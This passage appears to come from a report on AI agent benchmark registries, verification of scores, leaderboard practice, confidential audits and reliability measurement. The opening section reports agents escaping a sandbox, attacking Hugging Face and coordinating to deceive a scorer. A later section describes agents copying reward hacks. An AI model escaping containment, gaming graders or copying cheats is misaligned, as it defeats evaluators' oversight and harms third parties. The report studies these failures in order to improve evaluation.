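Some shortcuts take agents outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many public benchmarks and datasets. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unapproved board as they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. A "no internet access" entry in a result record describes the intended set-up, so someone still has to check the logs to find out whether the agents stayed offline.

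### How well reviewers catch shortcuts

Reviewers can't read tens of thousands of rollouts, so they use language models to search them for signs of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these model judges with two other ways to detect it, hidden tests and a check for edited test files, on programming tasks that made cheating easy. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

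Efroni (2026) is more pessimistic in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warning that human reviewers and model judges can both be unreliable. The two findings are compatible because the EvilGenie result covers unambiguous cheating, and it is harder to judge whether an agent broke an unwritten boundary. Efroni's remedy is to plant known, detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that software can record with certainty when an agent takes one. This reliably measures how often agents take the planted shortcuts but can miss others.

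Reviews for cheating mostly produce minimum figures. AISI describes its estimates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. NIST had people confirm every successful case it reported, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases its software overlooked. A report of no cheating is therefore weaker evidence than a report of cheating in three runs.

### What a registry can enforce

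A registry's power over these problems depends mainly on who runs the test.

| Defence | If the registry runs the test | If developers send in results |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on submissions | Enforceable | Limits the entries, but not private runs |
| Publication of every attempt | Enforceable for its own runs | Depends on the developer's honesty |
| Hidden or refreshed tasks | Enforceable, if model companies don't keep the prompts | Refreshing is possible; hiding is not, because developers need the tasks |
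| Review of logs | Enforceable | The registry can demand logs, but can't be sure it received all of them |

Limits on submissions reduce the gain from luck but don't remove it. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each provider to, for example, three private variants at once. If the variants were equally good, a limit of three attempts in total would cut the average gain on a 50-task benchmark from 10.6 points to 5.8. A cap on simultaneous variants reduces the gain less, because a provider can start another batch when one ends.

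Their other proposal, that a provider may never withdraw a score, is stronger because it turns repeated attempts into useful data. For an agent with a true success rate of 62%, the best of ten runs overstates performance by about 10.6 points, while the average of those runs is unbiased and has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Developers may dislike having every failed experiment published, but a registry could let them experiment freely on public tasks and then give the chosen version one official run on hidden tasks. A variant of this agent that scored 73% in development by luck would score 62% on average in the official run.

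Gray Swan comes close to this arrangement. It runs each new release itself, keeps its test items private and publishes every result. However, outsiders have to rely on its judgement about what counts as cheating in scenarios they can't fully inspect. A database such as Every Eval Ever can't do the same with results that others produce, but it could require developers to state how many runs preceded the submitted one. A developer who wanted to hide earlier runs would then have to lie about them rather than just leave them out.

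Log review also needs a rule for reporting passes obtained through shortcuts. The better rule is to count them as failures and publish their number, because dropping them from the results penalises the agent less for cheating. Suppose a reviewer finds that Booking Assistant obtained 3 of its 31 passes this way. If those runs count as failures, its score falls to 28 out of 50, or 56%. If the registry drops them, the score is 28 out of 47, or 60%.

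Publishing logs that show cheating could teach other agents to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of teammates' work. When they saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too, and most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The agents were also tested on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An agent that can browse a public archive during a test could learn from it in the same way, although an archive differs from a team's shared workspace. Registries should still publish these logs, because outsiders need them to check the scores, but they should block access to the archive from the test environment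 and search each new run for attempts to reach it.

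## Who registers agents, and who verifies the results?

Suppose Booking Assistant solved 26 of its 50 tasks, or 52%, but an engineer at the airline typed 31 into the announcement, so the published score is 62%. Whether anyone finds the mistake depends on whether a website copies the score, software checks the file that contains it, or another team runs the agent again. Registries use "verified" for several of these steps, although some would leave the wrong score in place.

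### A ladder of verification

The steps below run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Step | What it proves | Would it expose the wrong 62%? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer announces a score | The developer stands behind the number in public | No |
| A site copies the score from a paper | The number appeared in that paper | No |
| A file with the score passes format checks | The required fields are present and hold the right kind of data | No, because 0.62 is a valid score |
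| The registry's operator runs the agent | Someone other than the developer got this score with this set-up | Probably |
| An independent team reruns the test | The result doesn't depend on one team's machines or honesty | Probably, and a new grader could also expose a fault in the old one |
| An auditor examines confidential material | In the auditor's judgement, the private evidence supports the claim | Yes, if the auditor checks the logs |

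A new run might not expose the mistake, because an agent with a true success rate of 52% solves 31 or more of 50 tasks about one time in ten.

A stronger step doesn't always include the weaker ones. An auditor may read a company's confidential documents without running a single task. A perfectly formatted file may contain only the developer's own claim. Readers need to know which steps someone has taken, and a single "verified" mark doesn't show this. Reuel and colleagues found only one reporting party for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so second opinions are also rare.

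### Hugging Face's badges

Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026 to collect scores on the pages where people already look for models. A benchmark's owner adds a file that describes how to run the test, and Hugging Face puts the benchmark on an approved list. Each model's scores are stored in files on the model's page, and the benchmark's page gathers them into a leaderboard. Anyone can propose a score for any model by opening a *pull request*, a suggested change to the model's files.

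InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes the submissions as transparent, versioned and reproducible. "Transparent" and "versioned" are fair, because the site keeps a history of every change. "Reproducible" is too generous, because Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* says a score file needs only the benchmark, the task and the value, while the source and any notes on the set-up are optional.

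Badges tell readers more about where a score came from:

- "Community" means that someone has proposed the score in a pull request that the model's owner hasn't accepted.
- "Source" means that the file links to logs or some other source.
- "Verified" means that the file has a valid token, a kind of cryptographic receipt, showing that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with the Inspect AI harness.

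The "verified" badge is good evidence that a run took place where others can audit it. It doesn't show that the grader was right or that the settings were sensible, and a developer could presumably run the test ten times and submit only the best run.

Developers also have some control over what others report about them. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a model's owner can close pull requests and hide results on the model's Hugging Face page. If an outsider measured 52% and the developer reported 62%, the outsider's score might never appear beside the developer's. The outsider could still submit it to Every Eval Ever, where the developer has no such control.

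The Coalition has a converter that copies scores from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face. Before proposing a score, it checks for existing scores on the same benchmark and task and flags any that differ. But it handles only four benchmarks so far (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE and GSM8K), all question sets, and it skips models that have no page on Hugging Face. Booking Assistant would fit badly because the system attaches scores to models, and an agent's score doesn't belong on its model's page.

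Evaluation Cards, the site built on Every Eval Ever, has a different "verified" mark. The EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* explains that an organisation earns it by submitting data through an account linked to its official Hugging Face page. The mark proves who submitted the number, much as a signed agent card proves who published the card. If the airline submitted its mistyped 62% this way, the wrong number would still be marked as verified.

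### ARC Prize's two boards

ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, keeps verified and self-reported scores on separate leaderboards. It runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. The first two versions are puzzles with coloured grids, and in the third, the system plays games whose rules it must work out.

For the Verified Leaderboard, the foundation runs the tests itself on "semi-private" tasks, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the model companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to keep any data, and replaces the benchmark roughly once a year in case some tasks leak anyway. For ARC-AGI-3, it may test a model in two harnesses and report the results separately. One is a minimal harness that is the same for everyone, and the other includes the provider's own memory features.

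ARC Prize chooses what to test. To qualify, a commercial model service normally needs more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because ARC Prize reasons that a company with that many customers can't risk building a model that is good only at the test. Each test is a single official run that may cost at most $10,000. This prevents anyone from picking the best of ten runs, but the score is still noisy. On 120 tasks, a system that solves half has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

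Everyone else can use the Community Leaderboard, where ARC Prize applies only a light review. ARC Prize may select an exceptional entry for verification if its full code is public. It reads the code, swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs the system from a single notebook, which must finish within 12 hours. It accepts the new score only if it is within 10 percentage points of the score on public tasks for ARC-AGI-1, 3 points for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points for ARC-AGI-3.

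The idea is sound, because a much higher public score suggests that the developer tuned the system to the public tasks. But a 3-point limit looks too strict. If each set has 120 tasks and a system has a 30% chance of solving each one, its two scores will differ by more than 3 points about 60% of the time by chance alone.

In late November 2026, the highest score on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* was 100%, which an agent called Tycho achieved on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $2,986. Its developers reported the score themselves. Scores on those games can depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. One of ARC Prize's own entries, with as much human insight as possible built into its scaffold, scored 95.3%, while another, which used the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw, scored 5.2%. A high score on public games may therefore reflect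 the scaffold developers' insight more than the agent's ability to learn.

The name of the board is an imperfect guide to the evidence. ARC Prize itself ran the community entries that used semi-private tasks from the first two benchmarks, such as Jeremy Berman's 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also marks some verified results as "preview", meaning they are unofficial and may come from incomplete tests. Still, of the three "verified" labels, ARC Prize's is the strongest evidence about a score, because the foundation chooses the tasks and runs the test.

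### Corrections in Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever mostly stores results that other people produced, so its maintainers rarely know firsthand whether a score is right. Batzner and colleagues describe three roles in the project. Contributors submit records, converters and proposals. Community reviewers are volunteer experts who comment on changes to the format. Core maintainers accept submissions, maintain the software and make the final decision on contested questions. They try to agree on major changes, and if they can't, they record the majority's decision along with the objections.

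Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody may change its contents, because studies may already depend on it. To correct the airline's score, a contributor would submit a new record with 52%, and the two records would link to each other. If a record's source turned out to be faulty, the maintainers would mark the record as retracted and briefly explain why, but they wouldn't delete it.

These rules for corrections are only a proposal, since nobody had disputed a record when the paper appeared. Batzner and colleagues illustrate them with an invented case in which developers complain that a leaderboard tested their agent with an outdated harness. The maintainers would keep the record, mark it as disputed, link to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a new run.

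This preserves the history, but readers have to notice the marks. The "disputed" mark would go into the same open-ended field where contributors put an agent's name, so a program that downloads only the scores would miss it.

*Mizan* (2026), a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic with its own leaderboard, has already had to retract results. Its charts showed two published runs with scores near zero in one category. One model had done worse there than random guessing but was fine elsewhere, which pointed to a technical failure. The team publicly withdrew both runs, kept the records and retested the models. It later improved its harness and reran every model on the board, archiving the old runs as superseded. The team could make these repairs because it runs the tests itself, whereas Every Eval Ever would have to wait for a contributor to make them.

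### Who pays for checking

An honest developer can publish a misleading comparison by using different tasks or prompts from its rivals. ARC Prize gave this as a reason for starting its verified scores. An outside operator can remove that problem, but it needs money and access to models, and both often come from the companies it ranks.

When ARC Prize launched the verified programme, it also announced donations from five AI laboratories towards ARC-AGI-3. It has since published rules to protect its independence. It names its donors, who get no early access to hidden tasks and can't delay a result. Staff and board members with an interest in a laboratory stay out of decisions about it. ARC Prize publishes the result for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, and for a model that is already public within 30 days of finishing the test.

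Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether a result appeared on time, but they can't easily tell whether a donation affected the choice of models, because the foundation selects them at its own discretion and can't test everything. An academic panel reviews the policy and methods, but not individual results. The launch announcement said the panel would "audit" the verification process, which might lead readers to expect more.

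*HAL* receives funding from two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, and from three initiatives at Princeton. OpenAI and Google also gave it credits for running their models. These credits can affect which models appear on a leaderboard, even if they don't affect any scores, because they make some companies' models cheaper to test than others'. HAL left an expensive Anthropic model out of one benchmark because of the cost, though there is no sign that the donated credits influenced this decision.

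Rerunning evaluations costs far more for agents than for simple questions. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating about 230,000 evaluations in their database would cost $4,100 with a very cheap model, $221,000 with a mid-priced one and $368,000 with an expensive one. The higher figures include the cost of a second model as grader. All three assume each evaluation has 1,000 short questions, so at the middle price one question costs about a tenth of a cent. HAL's average agent rollout cost $1.84, on the order of a thousand times as much.

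A registry could save money by rerunning only a sample. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submissions, covering every organisation at least once per cycle and favouring results close to a failing grade. At HAL's prices, a 2% sample of its first study would have cost about $800. But this gives only modest protection. If an organisation submits ten results, one of them false, and the evaluator reruns one at random, the false result has a 90% chance of going undetected. The evaluator would also use the original test files, so a faulty grader would produce the same wrong score.

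*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes a prototype in which people who write or review test questions register with credentials such as an institutional email address and pay a deposit, which they lose if the system detects misconduct. At least three randomly chosen reviewers rate each test. The deposit could discourage careless or dishonest work, but it could also keep out unpaid volunteers, who do much of the checking now.

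ARC Prize instead pays people to have their results checked. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* announced a $150,000 fund that offered up to $2,500 for each new high score ARC Prize reproduced, enough for 60 at the full rate. A run may cost as much as $10,000, so a developer with an expensive system could still have to pay $7,500. ARC Prize intended this cost to encourage efficient code, but it also favours developers who have money.

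### When maintenance ends

Funding a new leaderboard is easier than funding the upkeep of an old one. HAL's team stopped adding new models, then archived its code repository in July 2026. Archiving a GitHub repository makes it read-only, so people can still copy the code but can't report faults or submit fixes there unless the owner unarchives it.

In mid-November, the front page of HAL still presented models from 2025 as the "top performing agents", although several newer generations of models had come out. A notice said that the team had paused updates, but the page didn't mention that the code had been archived. A visitor could easily mistake the list for a current ranking.

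The airline list on that page also shows how a known fault can remain after a correction. It lists the Generalist scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Tool-Calling scaffold with o4-mini at 56% each, although HAL added a note after Liu's report telling readers not to compare those two scaffolds directly.

HAL's numbers also appear in other databases. Every Eval Ever, for example, has copies of HAL's scores and costs for CORE-Bench Hard. Its records can't be changed, so correcting a cost would mean adding a new record. Someone would have to work out the correct cost from the logs, because the HAL team hasn't recalculated the cost column.

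The HAL team still answered Liu's report after that, so upkeep hasn't ended completely. But it now depends on the goodwill of researchers who have moved on to another project, which is probably common for leaderboards funded by research grants. Reuel and colleagues want benchmark documentation to say who is responsible for maintenance, how users can report faults and what will happen when the benchmark retires. Leaderboard documentation should cover the same points. At a minimum, a closed leaderboard should show the date of its last run instead of "top performing" and list known faults beside the scores they affect.

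### When the evidence is confidential

AI companies hold much evidence that no public registry contains, such as logs of how their own staff use agents. An outside auditor can examine it only with the company's permission. The best-documented example of such access is Anthropic's work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, leaving out some material from its internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed the section on misalignment, which means a model acting on aims its developer doesn't want. The reviewers relied only on the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models' abilities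 were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues also came to think that the company's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader could have checked every sentence in the public report and still come away with too favourable a view. Rerunning a public benchmark wouldn't have helped, because the missing evidence was about monitoring.

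Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review but did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusion before publication. That power still matters because the public would probably never learn of a review that a company blocked.

The terms for later reviews changed in October 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still redact evidence. It argues that some information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users, and that evaluators can examine it and publish their reasoning instead.

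The first results came out in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR had seen far more evidence than in October, but readers had to take more of the argument on trust.

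How far METR's reviews can be trusted depends partly on whether METR can risk displeasing a company that controls its access. The published reviews are encouraging, because an evaluator afraid of losing access would probably have been gentler. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined an earlier report from February 2026, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said that they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

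Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face about similar work. If those talks succeed, Hugging Face, which hosts many public scores, will have private access to one of the developers behind them and should disclose that beside the scores.

A short statement about redactions makes confidential audits much easier to interpret, because it tells readers how much of the argument depends on evidence they can't see. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that the redacted material wasn't important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. In November it said almost the opposite about its assessment of Anthropic.

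### What evaluators should share

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's principles for such decisions appear in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry ministry. It belongs to a series by an international network of government AI institutes. The default is to be as open as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose five things:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to
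- what they measured and how
- the exact model or system, with its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflict of interest

ISED calls for almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better.

Evaluators may have good reasons to withhold three kinds of material. Some test questions contain dangerous information, for example about weapons. Descriptions of successful attacks on a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for other attackers. Ordinary test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. To address this last problem, ISED suggests publishing only part of a test and giving the rest to an impartial third party. According to ISED, the hidden part has to be large, because developers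 can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

Under the principles, the public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes get more sensitive details, and the developer gets whatever it needs to repair its system. If a trick question had made Booking Assistant reveal another passenger's address, the public entry could state how often this happened, while only the airline and a government institute would see the question's wording. When evaluators can't publish a dataset, ISED wants them to explain how they built and validated it, perhaps with made-up examples.

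ISED's three reasons for withholding all concern harm to the public or to the test. Anthropic's reason for its November redactions, that the evidence could help other developers, isn't among them. It may still be a good reason, since faster progress at rival companies could create risks. But it coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes it harder for outsiders to assess.

### The law in December 2026

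Few of these checks are compulsory. Official rules for AI mostly apply to companies and their products, and none of the five rules below creates a public register of benchmark scores.

| Rule | What it covers | What the public can see | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act database | Systems, each with a named provider | Most entries, but not those for policing, migration and border control | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027 |
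| New York's RAISE Act | Registers developers | The developers' safety frameworks | Registration is open; the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers, without a register | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits of developers | No audits yet | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| White House commitments | Developers that volunteered | The pledge itself | Companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

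The EU has delayed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the duty to register, by 16 months from the original start date of 2 August 2026. Authorities can see the restricted entries, but the public can't.

New York's law applies to large developers of the most advanced models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework describing how they manage serious risks, and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. California allows 15 days for incident reports, which go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests. It also protects whistleblowers.

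California comes closest to requiring published results. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, SB 53 requires it to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer writes these summaries itself, so they count as announcements on the ladder, although a false one now has legal consequences.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor could find problems that a developer's summary leaves out. The benefit to the public will depend on how much of each audit is released.

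The federal commitments are voluntary. Anthropic says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) names six companies that have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor may worry about losing the contract.

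Booking Assistant would probably fall outside all five. It isn't on the EU's list of high-risk systems, and the airline doesn't train frontier models, however large its revenue. The company that makes the model inside Booking Assistant may have to register in New York, but a traveller couldn't learn from that entry which agent changed a flight or how well it makes such changes.

### Should registration be compulsory?

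The best argument for a compulsory register is that voluntary disclosure leaves out the companies with the most to hide. When the AI Agent Index team asked developers to check their entries, it got substantive comments on only four of 30 agents. A legal duty would give every company the same reason to answer, and careful companies would no longer look worse than silent ones for publishing their problems.

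Accountability also requires a complete list of agents. If an agent charges a traveller's card twice, the traveller has to find out who runs the agent, and a voluntary directory is least likely to include the worst operators. A stable registration number would let regulators connect incident reports about the same agent, even if its owner renamed it.

A government register can make weak evidence look official. A company fills in its own entry, and checking that the form is complete does not verify the results. Buyers may still read "registered" as "approved". The risk would be greatest if the form asked for scores, because companies would have a legal reason to publish some number and a commercial reason to choose the most flattering one. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules encourage this kind of gaming.

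Agents also change too often for most official forms. The invented Booking Assistant changed three times in six months under one version number. If the law required a new filing after every change, small companies would spend a lot of time on paperwork, but with annual filings, the entry would often describe an agent that no longer existed. A revenue threshold like New York's exempts small companies, including any whose agents handle thousands of payments.

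It is also unclear what would count as one agent. On some platforms, a customer can build a new agent in minutes. Registering every agent would make the useful entries hard to find, while registering only the platform would hide the differences between its agents.

These objections are stronger against compulsory scores than against compulsory names. A law could reasonably require any company whose agents spend other people's money or change their records to register a responsible person, a contact address and the model supplier, and to keep dated records of every version. That would cost little and help a harmed customer even if the entry contained no test results. For scores, the law could require companies to keep their logs and show them to an independent auditor on request. The auditor could then find that the airline's published 31 successes were really 26, which no registration form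 would reveal.

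## What do registry scores leave out about agents in use?

Suppose a new version of Booking Assistant solves 80% of its test tasks, and an auditor confirms the figure. The airline still doesn't know how the failures are spread across tasks. If the agent has an 80% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, its pass@5 (at least one success in five tries) is about 99.97%, but its pass^5 (success in all five) is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

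Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can test all five and keep one that works. An airline's agent gets one attempt per traveller, and a bad attempt may already have charged a card, so the airline should care more about pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed.

A rival agent could also average 80% by always solving 40 of the 50 tasks and always failing the other 10. Its pass@5 and pass^5 would both be 80%. The airline could find out which ten kinds of request fail and send those to its staff, whereas with Booking Assistant it would have to check every booking. Readers of a registry that stores only one attempt per task can't tell these two agents apart.

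### HAL's reliability study

HAL's team now studies this problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They took four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, and split them into twelve measures.

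| Dimension | What it covers | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, steps and costs stay the same | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Reworded requests, tool faults with a 20% probability, renamed or reordered data |
| Predictability | Whether the agent knows when it has probably failed | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
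| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | A language model reads the logs |

Outcome consistency is calculated for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. Booking Assistant's true value would be 0.36 and its rival's would be 1. An agent that fails every time also gets 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, one agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another solves 50.3% and scores 0.55.

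Scores based on five runs also overstate how consistent agents are. With a true success rate of 80%, Booking Assistant would score about 0.49 on average, because five runs agree by luck fairly often. An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault. It gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, and the team corrected it after four readers noticed the mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. They found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

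The size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the team built the reliability score. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 on it, which leaves little room to improve. Predictability, another third, ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, partly because its formula rewards accuracy. An agent that always claimed to be certain would get a predictability score exactly equal to its success rate. Consistency ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84 even though its scores aren't close to the maximum, which makes it the best evidence for the team's conclusion.

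The team also found that models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they haven't become better at identifying which tasks they got wrong. Identifying the failures matters more to the airline. If Booking Assistant reported 80% confidence after every booking, its confidence would match its success rate, but the airline couldn't use it to decide which bookings to check.

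The study's limits probably make real agents look more reliable than they are. The team set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, which removes one source of variation. It also used only one scaffold per benchmark, although a different scaffold can change how models compare. Stronger models released since mid-2026 may behave differently.

### Inside a safety score of 0.96

The tracker's detailed records show differences between tasks that a summary can leave out. On Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, so an average would understate consistency on τ-bench and overstate it on GAIA.

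The safety figure needs even more unpacking. The team multiplies the share of cases in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those cases, and subtracts the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agent broke a rule in 6.4% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6:

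1 − 0.064 × 0.6 ≈ 0.96

An agent that broke a rule in 15% of cases, always with low severity, would also score 0.96. The airline would much prefer this agent if its violations were small procedural lapses and the first agent's were wrong charges. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models on τ-bench.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. The same reasoning applies within the safety score, so a registry should publish the number of violations at each level of severity.

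### How companies test agents before use

Most of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) don't choose agents by benchmark score. The researchers interviewed 20 teams whose agents already served real users, and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. The other five built their own benchmark sets.

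The interviews suggest why public benchmarks were of little use. Teams in regulated fields found no public data and spent months collecting and labelling their own. One company that makes voice agents adapts the tools and dialogue for each client, so no standard test fits. When an agent handles insurance approvals, the first sign of a mistake may be lost money or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. One team kept old models running beside new ones because upgrading, even to a more capable model, could break its workflow.

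Companies also deploy a different system from the one a registry tests. In 68% of 60 survey answers about deployed agents, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a largely fixed sequence of tasks, and some let the agent read data but not change anything.

Suppose the original Booking Assistant, with its 62% success rate, sends each booking to an employee who catches nine in ten of its mistakes. Then 3.8% of travellers get a wrong booking (0.38 × 0.1), but the employee has to correct about a third of all bookings. The public score helps the airline estimate that workload, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the employee will miss. Employees may well miss more if the agent is usually right.

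The survey is weaker evidence than the interviews. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, so it shows only that 74% use human checks, among other methods. The participants came largely from the researchers' networks and answered in 2025, and some companies have probably loosened their limits since. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

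### Public offices and local users

A tax or benefits office has to treat people equally and follow a lawful procedure, as well as reach the right result. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew on research into public administration to set five criteria for a useful benchmark:

- It tests the connected steps of a process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
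- It uses realistic tasks and data.
- It covers work that public bodies do, or work under the same legal demands.
- It reports what the agent costs to run.
- It reports fairness, such as whether the agent works equally well for different groups.

The team compared a language model's labels with the team's own on a sample of 54 papers, then used the model to screen about 1,300. No benchmark met all five criteria. Cost appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness in 1.9%, and only one paper included both. The team found eight process-based benchmarks for the public sector, in fields such as courts, climate finance and logistics.

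The count of eight is uncertain. In the comparison, the model labelled 27.3% of papers as process-based and the human reviewers only 8.8%, so some of the eight may not qualify. The model also labelled public-sector work more strictly than the reviewers did, so it may have missed others. The finding that no benchmark meets every criterion is more reliable, because only one paper reported both cost and fairness, and wrong labels on the other criteria could therefore have hidden at most one exception.

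A fairness figure would also be useful to the airline. Suppose 40 of its 50 test tasks are in English and 10 are in Hindi, and Booking Assistant solves 28 of the English tasks and 3 of the Hindi ones. Its overall score is 62%, but it solves 70% of the English tasks and only 30% of the Hindi ones. Ten tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the result is enough to justify more testing in Hindi before launch.

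The airline can't assume that agents will always do better in English. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes how government institutes and other bodies from several countries used tasks in nine languages to test whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Agents did slightly better in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, but for some models and risks they did as well or better in other languages.

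### What can go wrong between the request and the result

A pass-or-fail grader gives every failure the same score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In HAL's logs, they found agents that booked flights with the wrong card. If Booking Assistant has 19 failures, a buyer needs to know whether it declined to book or charged someone else's card.

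Successful runs can also contain harmful steps. Kapoor and colleagues found that on SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents had at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. An agent can try again in a test environment, but in a real payment system, a call that seems to fail may have gone through, so a second try could charge the traveller twice. An agent could also open another passenger's record by mistake, notice the error, change the right booking and still pass because the final database would be correct.

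The agent's surroundings also change after the test. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with faulty tools and rearranged data, but they warn that the changes they tested covered only part of what happens in practice. The tests didn't include a move to a new database structure, for example. They recommend repeating tests over time and using benchmarks that can generate new variations.

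Scores for individual agents are a poor guide to how well those agents work together. Suppose a traveller's assistant uses one agent for the flight, one for the hotel and one for insurance, and each succeeds 90% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three bookings will succeed about 73% of the time (0.9³). The real figure could be lower because of faults that testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal. For example, if the flight dates change and the flight agent doesn't report it, the hotel agent may book the old dates.

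### How far model judges disagree with people

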